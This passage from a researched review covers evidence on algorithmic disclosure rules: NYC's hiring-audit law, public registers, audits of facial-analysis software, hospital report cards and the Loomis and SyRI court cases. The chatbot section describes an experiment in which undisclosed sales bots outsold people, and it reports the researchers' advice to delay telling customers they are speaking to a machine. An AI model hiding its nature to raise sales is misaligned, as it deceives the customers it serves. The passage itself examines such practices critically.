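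The stakes were low too. Participants who classified hotel reviews earned an extra 12 cents for each correct answer, and those who priced apartments in the first two experiments got a flat $2.50. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were more realistic, because they were professionals doing familiar work at their normal rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. But the candidates were not actually waiting for an interview, and no one could complain about an unfair rejection. A loan officer who might have to defend a refusal to an applicant or a regulator might read an explanation more carefully. He might also follow the model more closely, because blaming the software is safer than admitting he overruled it.

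Few participants in these experiments had actually been refused something important. Someone who needs a loan has more reason to study a refusal letter than an online worker has to study a pricing model, but she may also be upset, short of time or afraid of harming her next application. Kizilcec's students had a real grade at stake, but not a home or an income.

The researchers also controlled what the explanations contained and kept the model the same throughout, whereas a lender can change both. If a lender learned that explanations make staff accept more advice, good and bad, it could use them to speed up decisions rather than to find mistakes. A loan officer who noticed an error in Alice's case could help her only if company policy allowed him to overrule the score, a constraint that participants in these experiments did not face.

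## Compliance studies of disclosure rules

Compliance studies check whether organisations follow disclosure rules, mostly by looking for the required documents and counting them. To comply, an organisation first has to accept that a rule applies to it, then write the document and put it where people will find it. Experiments don't test these steps, because the researchers make sure that participants see the explanation or notice.

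The most closely studied rule is Local Law 144, a New York City law on hiring software. Researchers have searched for the documents it requires, interviewed the auditors who produce them, and contacted employers. State officials have examined how well the city enforces it.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers software that scores, classifies or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that this notice must name the qualifications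 and characteristics that the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, the same figure used in the 80% rule of thumb in US employment law. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

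A ratio below 0.8 fails the rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Any benefit from the law must therefore come from disclosure. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the law's supporters expected informed job seekers, reputational pressure and a market for auditors to push employers towards fairer tools.

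The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs, and both also use an interview and a work test, the law would apply to one that weights the score at 40% and the other two at 30% each, but not to one that weights all three equally. An applicant turned down by both could not tell which of them owed her a notice. Groves and colleagues also point out that the definition leaves out software whose weights people set by hand, even if they set them to discriminate.

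### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as a determined job seeker might. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

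The researchers drew most of the employers from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. They also deliberately included employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search, which had turned up reports from 14 employers. The final sample was a random 391 of the 511 eligible employers (77%). If all 14 were eligible, about 11 of them would have been sampled, and they could account for more than half of the 18 reports. The rate among employers in general may therefore be lower than the study's 5%. The study may also have undercounted notices, because the students did not apply for any jobs and so could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

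These numbers look like evidence of widespread law-breaking, but the researchers argue that nobody can draw that conclusion. They call the situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document breaks the law because only the employer knows whether the law applies. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and several of them are lawful:

| Why the students might have found nothing | Whether the employer broke the law |
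|---|---|
| It uses no hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is mistaken |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It has had an audit but decided not to post the results | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
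| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to see |

The study therefore counts the employers that visibly complied, but it cannot give a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Consumer Reports, a US consumer group, emailed the employers for the researchers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others sent audit reports the search had missed, which suggests a job seeker could easily miss them too. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York. This is the study's clearest sign that the law changed an employer's conduct, but it doesn't show that applicants benefited, since they would have been worse off if the company's recruiters were more biased than its software.

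The documents were also hard to find and use. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. Some employers put the documents in a website footer, others in a list of careers questions or a drop-down menu. The documents were easily confused with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits, and only 31% of those that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

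The researchers judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law does not even require a report to explain that a lower impact ratio means a worse result for the group. It also does not require any figures for human recruiters, so a woman who read that a tool had an impact ratio of 0.75 for women might avoid it even if the recruiters who would otherwise read her application had a ratio of 0.6.

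### Why the published audits looked so favourable

Some employers had posted the same report as another employer or their software vendor, so the 18 audit reports included only 13 distinct ones. These gave 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, which suggests that the posted audits make New York's hiring software look more even-handed than it is.

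One explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half the audits include a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results post them, but only two of the other 50 do, the public sees 42 audits, and 95% of them look fair.

Employers had a financial reason not to publish their results. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. A federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in it, so a lawyer might sensibly advise a client to risk the fine. This incentive was strongest for employers with low ratios, whose results the public most needed to see.

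There is some direct evidence of selective publication. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, in which case it no longer had to post anything. The researchers accept that their data cannot prove selective publication, and that measurement errors could also have made the results look better.

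The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted 20% of their impact ratios for this reason. The rule has a sound statistical basis, because a single decision can move a small group across the 0.8 line. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, a group just under the limit might have 19 members. If the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50%, selecting eight of the 19 gives a ratio of 0.84, while selecting seven gives 0.74. But most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups, whose members therefore can't learn from the audits how the tools treat them. One report gave no ratios by race at all.

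### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. The law requires employers to arrange audits, although vendors usually build the tools, and auditors had great difficulty getting data from either. Auditors also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the law was vague about this.

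The interviews help explain why so many employers could say the law did not apply to them. Groves and colleagues attribute this to industry lobbying, which they say narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They also read the 46 comments the city received on its final draft of the rules. Civil society groups submitted 13 and software developers seven, but labour unions were barely represented.

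This evidence has limits. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits did not take part. Auditors also earn more if more employers need audits, so they have an interest in a broader law. However, they see audits that employers never publish, which a search of public websites cannot find.

### The state's check on the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach" and said that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination.

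In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the audit found the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer she was complaining about.

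The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem. An applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software ranked her, and she cannot know how much weight the employer gave its ranking.

The state Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because the violations are only potential and some companies may have had more than one, the count does not show how many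 of the 32 broke the law.

All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so a study that only counted posted documents would have recorded them all as compliant. The department took the companies' names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Because it scrutinized only employers that had published an audit, cautious employers had one more reason not to publish one.

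The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak, since the department had hardly looked for such evidence. Timko and Schmidt report that it fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints, seek technical advice, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where necessary. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had identified. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, so the department seems to have been passive at least partly by choice.

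### What has changed since the audit

The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the council in May that the department had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and others, but none concerned Local Law 144.

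Hiring tools may soon get more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their hiring tools. The department has a new research and analytics division, which could help it look for violations without waiting for complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The city is better equipped to enforce Local Law 144 than it was during the Comptroller's audit, but more staff and a tougher tone do not show that more employers comply.

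Other states have adopted only parts of New York's law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Illinois also prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect, which New York's law does not. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, requires a written notice that names the tool and describes its purpose and data, but it doesn't require a bias audit. Legislators dropped a provision that would have required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision. Even if a compliance study in Connecticut found that every employer provided the required notice, it might not show whether any tool was biased or whether any rejected applicant knew the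 reasons for the rejection.

Australia's notice requirement is even lighter. From 10 December 2026, its privacy law requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of automated decisions they make that could significantly affect people, and the kinds of personal information they use in them. An applicant like Alice would receive no information about her own case, and would learn of the system only if she read that part of the policy.

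### Public registers and databases

Governments also ask their own agencies to disclose the systems they use. New York City publishes an annual register of its agencies' algorithmic tools. The register includes a tool if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, 2026). Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) quotes a city spokesman saying that the latest edition documented a record number of tools. But the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so a record could mean that agencies are using more of them, reporting more of them, or both.

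Britain has a similar register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had contained only 33 records that January. This seems very few for a whole government, but nobody outside the departments knew how many tools should have been listed. That total could be easier to establish for public bodies than under Local Law 144, because a government can order its own departments to search their contracts and list every tool they find.

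The European Union's database of content-moderation decisions contains more entries than anyone could read. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users reasons when they remove or restrict content, and must send a copy of each statement to this public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from late 2023. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X's entries had the most inconsistencies. Researchers could use the entries to compare companies, but only after working out which were reliable.

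### Disclosure by AI developers

Most information about how companies build large AI models is published voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models' data, construction, and use. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the drop does not mean that every developer had become more secretive. The index measures only disclosure, so a developer can get a point for describing its training data even if it collected the data in a way that many people would object to.

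A developer can instead show its evidence to outsiders in confidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

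Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is a version of the lender's argument about trade secrets, though the stated worry here is that rivals would speed up a risky technology. Readers of the public version learned METR's conclusion but had to trust its judgement of the evidence. The conclusion was still valuable because METR could check the company's own account. METR found that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Someone checking only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have marked the company as compliant.

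## Field studies of whether disclosure changed conduct

A company can publish every document a rule requires and still treat people as it did before. To find out whether disclosure changed its conduct, researchers have to compare what the company did with what it would otherwise have done. In a field experiment, they randomly choose which real customers get the information. More often, someone publishes information about some organisations but not others, and researchers compare how the two groups behave afterwards.

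Few field studies of disclosure deal with algorithms, and most of those cover short periods. The best evidence on the effects of disclosure over several years comes from restaurants and hospitals.

### Naming companies whose software made mistakes

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The test, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The researchers sent the companies the results privately in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

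Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the original audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
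| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their products, and errors fell most for darker-skinned women. Errors for lighter-skinned men barely changed because the products had made hardly any before.

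The audit probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates, and IBM had a new version ready in time for Buolamwini to present its results alongside the original ones. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Face recognition was also improving across the industry. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the audit and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, so neither was typical of the companies the audit had left out.

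The companies might also have tuned their products to the test. They did not have the researchers' photographs, but the published paper explained how to recreate the set, and IBM built its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, which would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the guesses about which its software was more than 99% confident.

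Later tests suggest that companies fixed what the auditors had measured and little else. *Saving Face* (2020) used photographs of celebrities to test products from Amazon and Microsoft, after researchers had publicly audited both companies and Amazon had updated its software. Both companies had their smallest gaps between groups on gender, the task on which they had faced public criticism. When the same products guessed people's ages, the error rates for the best-served and worst-served groups differed by about 29 percentage points. A US government laboratory also tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. They wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program.

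To fix the reported error, IBM compiled more varied training photographs from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to let a company use their faces for this purpose. Greater accuracy also did not settle whether the police should use such software. IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police for a time. Campaigners had cited the audit, but these decisions came during mass protests over racial equality, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

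*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes other audits that had good results. Twitter opened its image-cropping software to outside testing after users noticed that it favoured white faces, and an external audit of a Dutch student-grant algorithm led to recourse for the people affected. These examples show that disclosure can work, but not how often, because people tend to write about audits that achieved something. The paper also notes that the public usually never hears about problems a company corrects before release.

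### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the people who receive it. *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot told customers at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7% compared with the undisclosed chatbot.

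Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot. Luo and colleagues treat this as a prejudice that reduces the company's sales. But a customer might reasonably not want to buy a financial product from a machine, however competent, and the size of the fall in sales suggests that many people cared about something the company would otherwise have hidden. The experiment did not establish whether customers who declined to buy were better or worse off.

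The effect was smaller among customers who had used AI before, so it may have shrunk now that many more people use chatbots. It was also smaller when the disclosure came late, and Luo and colleagues recommend late disclosure to limit lost sales. A rule that required disclosure during the call without specifying when would therefore let companies avoid most of the effect. This result is stronger than the laboratory findings that people place less trust in those who admit to using AI, because these customers were making real purchases.

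These customers could refuse the offer without being worse off. If Alice's lender tells her at the start that software will decide her application, she can also withdraw, but she will still need a loan, and other lenders may use similar software.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are the usual example of a disclosure rule that worked. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county voted for the grades a month later, and they took effect in January 1998. Jin and Leslie measured the results in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, using inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions.

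Before restaurants posted hygiene grades, their revenue had no relation to their hygiene scores, presumably because few customers knew the scores. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%, but kitchens were not necessarily cleaner, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away. They also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which lenient scoring could not reduce, and found that the grades had lowered them by about 20%.

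This last finding became famous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that it was cited in 61% of the debates they examined over whether to introduce grades elsewhere. The three researchers had believed the finding themselves, and discovered the problem with it only while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle.

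Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained data going back to 1983 and found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to the Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grades, they found almost the same "effect".

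A better comparison is therefore between Los Angeles and its neighbours. Measured in logarithms, where a change of 0.01 is roughly 1%, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in Los Angeles and by 0.19 in the rest of Southern California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses, which kitchen hygiene should not affect, rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The estimated effect of the grades is the difference between the changes in food-related illness, minus the difference between the changes in other digestive illness:

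(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

This is practically zero. Jin and Leslie's model gives −0.28 for the same comparison because it assumes that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, food-related illness fell there and other illness rose, so the model's single trend is nearly flat. Against that trend, Los Angeles looks much better than its neighbours on food-related illness and much worse on the rest, and both errors inflate the estimated benefit of the grades.

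Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles compared with the state as a whole. They accept that the fall was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because they tested for this effect and found no sign of it, and such an effect could not explain why illness had started to fall before 1998.

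Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good reason to think that customers responded to the grades. But the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that inspectors had not simply become more generous. Without those data, it is less certain that the kitchens got cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, had already found problems with how grading works. These included inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project's summary. The account of the grades in Fung and colleagues' book relies on the illness finding and now looks too favourable.

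How officials present a grade also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added a warning for only the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get another. The city already produced these scores, so the effect came from showing them where people chose restaurants.

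### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look worse for taking difficult cases. But surgeons can see risks in a patient that are not in the state's database, and can improve their published records by refusing to operate on patients with those risks.

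A hospital can reduce its published death rate while more people die. Suppose it operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. On average, 3.6 of these 100 patients die. If the hospital turns away ten of the sicker patients, its death rate falls from 3.6% to 2.9%. But if 20% of those ten die without surgery, average deaths among the original 100 patients rise to 4.6.

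Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying all elderly Medicare patients who had heart attacks, including those who never had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little choice about whom they admit. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994.

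After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4–5% less ill than those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier, so surgeons seem to have chosen easier cases. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier patients because of the report cards. The number of bypass operations rose, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients.

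Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was less clear, because the increase was significant only under one assumption about when the report cards took effect. Hospital spending also rose. But patients became better matched to hospitals, with more of the sickest going to teaching hospitals, and healthier heart attack patients became slightly less likely to return with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the policy did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

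By contrast, California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports that researchers at Duke University found that access to bypass surgery in New York did not decline and that results "improved markedly". This can be consistent with the harm Dranove and colleagues found, because if surgeons replace sick patients with healthier ones, the number of operations can rise and results can improve while the people who no longer get surgery suffer. But Dranove and colleagues' data end in 1994, and hospitals that first protected their figures by avoiding sick patients may later have improved their care.

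There is also evidence that surgeons improved for reasons unrelated to money. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, separated two ways in which Pennsylvania's report cards might affect a surgeon. They could change how many patients he attracted, or give him new information about how he compared with his colleagues. The response to the new information was four times as large as the response to profit. Disclosure can therefore work even if nobody switches providers, which matters for decisions in which people have no choice of provider.

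The research on hospitals as a whole is mixed. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* describes three ways published results could improve care: patients choose better hospitals, hospitals discover their weaknesses, or hospitals act to protect their reputations. According to *Perceived barriers to effective implementation of public reporting of hospital performance data*, reviews suggest that publication prompts hospitals to make changes, but it is uncertain whether patients choose different hospitals or end up healthier.

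### The case against mandatory disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think legislators should largely give up on disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of that name, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, blame legislators, who like disclosure rules for political reasons; companies, which have little incentive to make their disclosures useful; and recipients, who cannot use them.

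Part of the trouble is the number of disclosures. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book, recounts its description of a day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure he meets. He pauses the morning news to read the small print in an advertisement, then reads the warning label on his toaster and the nutrition facts on his breakfast. Each disclosure might be worth reading if it were the only one. A notice that a lender uses automated decision-making would compete for attention with all of these and with the rest of the loan documents.

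Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to ask which problems need regulation and what kind would help. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Another reviewer in The Regulatory Review agrees with them that disclosure mostly fails, but calls this a symptom of a deeper failure to regulate markets. On this view, a disclosure rule can do harm by giving legislators an excuse to do nothing else. This criticism could apply to Colorado, which replaced a duty to take reasonable care with a rule based mainly on notices.

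The field evidence supports a narrower version of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim. Restaurant customers did respond to letter grades posted in windows, so the claim that disclosure cannot work is too strong. But in the clearest case of companies improving an algorithm, researchers tested the products, journalists reported the results, and the companies responded, without ordinary people having to read anything. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections apply much better to a notice that Alice has to read, understand and act on than to a public test that embarrasses her lender.

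### When publicity would work on a lender

The companies in the facial-analysis audit had several reasons to respond. Their customers were software developers, who could switch to a rival's product. The audit named three competitors, so each risked losing customers if it was the last to improve. Fixing the problem was also good for business because the new versions made fewer mistakes overall. Lenders would have a similar incentive to fix an error that made them refuse profitable borrowers. They would have much less reason to fix an error that cost them nothing, or to approve less profitable borrowers who were entitled to fairer treatment.

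The auditors also needed no permission, since anyone could buy access to the software and send it photographs. Outsiders cannot so easily send a lender thousands of fictitious applications. If they rely on the lender to publish its own results, the lender may withhold the bad ones, as some employers in New York seem to have done, or pick a flattering measure, as IBM did.

A simple rating might help people who have not yet applied. If a regulator published the share of each lender's refusals that were later overturned, and comparison sites showed it next to the interest rate, some applicants would probably avoid the worst lenders. The rating would work only if enough people asked for a review. It would do little for Alice after her refusal, and nothing for someone whose benefits an agency has stopped, because she cannot apply for them elsewhere.

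Kolstad's result suggests that showing staff their own mistakes could change their conduct even where people cannot choose. But surgeons see their patients, care about their skill and learn who died. A lender's staff never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid, so the lender would first have to find out, perhaps by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Its staff also might not take as much pride in the accuracy of a purchased model as surgeons take in their own work.

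The report cards also give reason for caution about which figures to publish. Suppose a lender that must publish its approval rates approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, which fails the 80% rule of thumb. If the lender then uses an online eligibility check to discourage 30 of the Black applicants it would have refused from applying, it approves 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%. The ratio rises to 0.95, although the lender has made no more loans. To detect this, a regulator would have to count everyone who might have needed a loan, including those who never applied, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients.

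## Case reports from courts and public agencies

People whom a lender discourages from applying leave little trace in the data, but a few people have gone to court over bad decisions made by software. Judges can order companies and agencies to hand over material that researchers cannot get, so court rulings describe in unusual detail what people learned about a system and whether knowing it helped them.

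### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with taking part in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge's presentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the program that more often wrongly predicted reoffending by Black defendants than by white ones. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

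COMPAS was opaque because its developer, Northpointe, treated the way the program weighed the factors as a trade secret. Loomis could read his scores and the answers they were based on, but neither he nor the judge could find out how the program turned those answers into scores. He appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation.

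In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis had been able to check his answers and his criminal record and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) interprets the ruling as accepting a secret method when the court has a separate rationale for its decision.

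The court did order a different kind of disclosure, requiring later sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to include a written warning for the judge. The warning had to state that Northpointe would not reveal how the program calculated the scores, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that in some studies researchers had questioned its treatment of minority offenders, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing. The court also told judges not to use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

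A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high for the defendant in front of her, or by how much. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, partly for this reason. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and that the lawyers on both sides could give few answers about how it worked. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

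Checking one's answers is also less useful than the court suggested. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a wrong answer in his assessment but could not show that it had affected the result, because he did not know how much weight it carried. Rerunning the program with the answer corrected would have shown whether the error mattered, without revealing the formula.

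Nothing changed for Loomis himself. His sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### A system that a Dutch court could not check

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Legislation from 2014 let agencies combine up to 17 categories of records on the residents of an area, including work, debts, housing and education. A risk model compared the records with indicators and picked out people who seemed worth investigating. The ministry could keep their names in a register for up to two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell them.

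Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state over SyRI. They described it as a predictive system that might learn from the data, while the state said it only compared records against fixed indicators. The state would not publish the model or the indicators because it feared fraudsters would adapt. It also did not give the court any information that would let the judges test its description.

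In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But it held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because SyRI was not transparent enough and nobody could verify how it worked. The government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and without seeing the model the court could not tell whether it was discriminating against the people who lived there. The legislation lost its binding force, and the state did not appeal.

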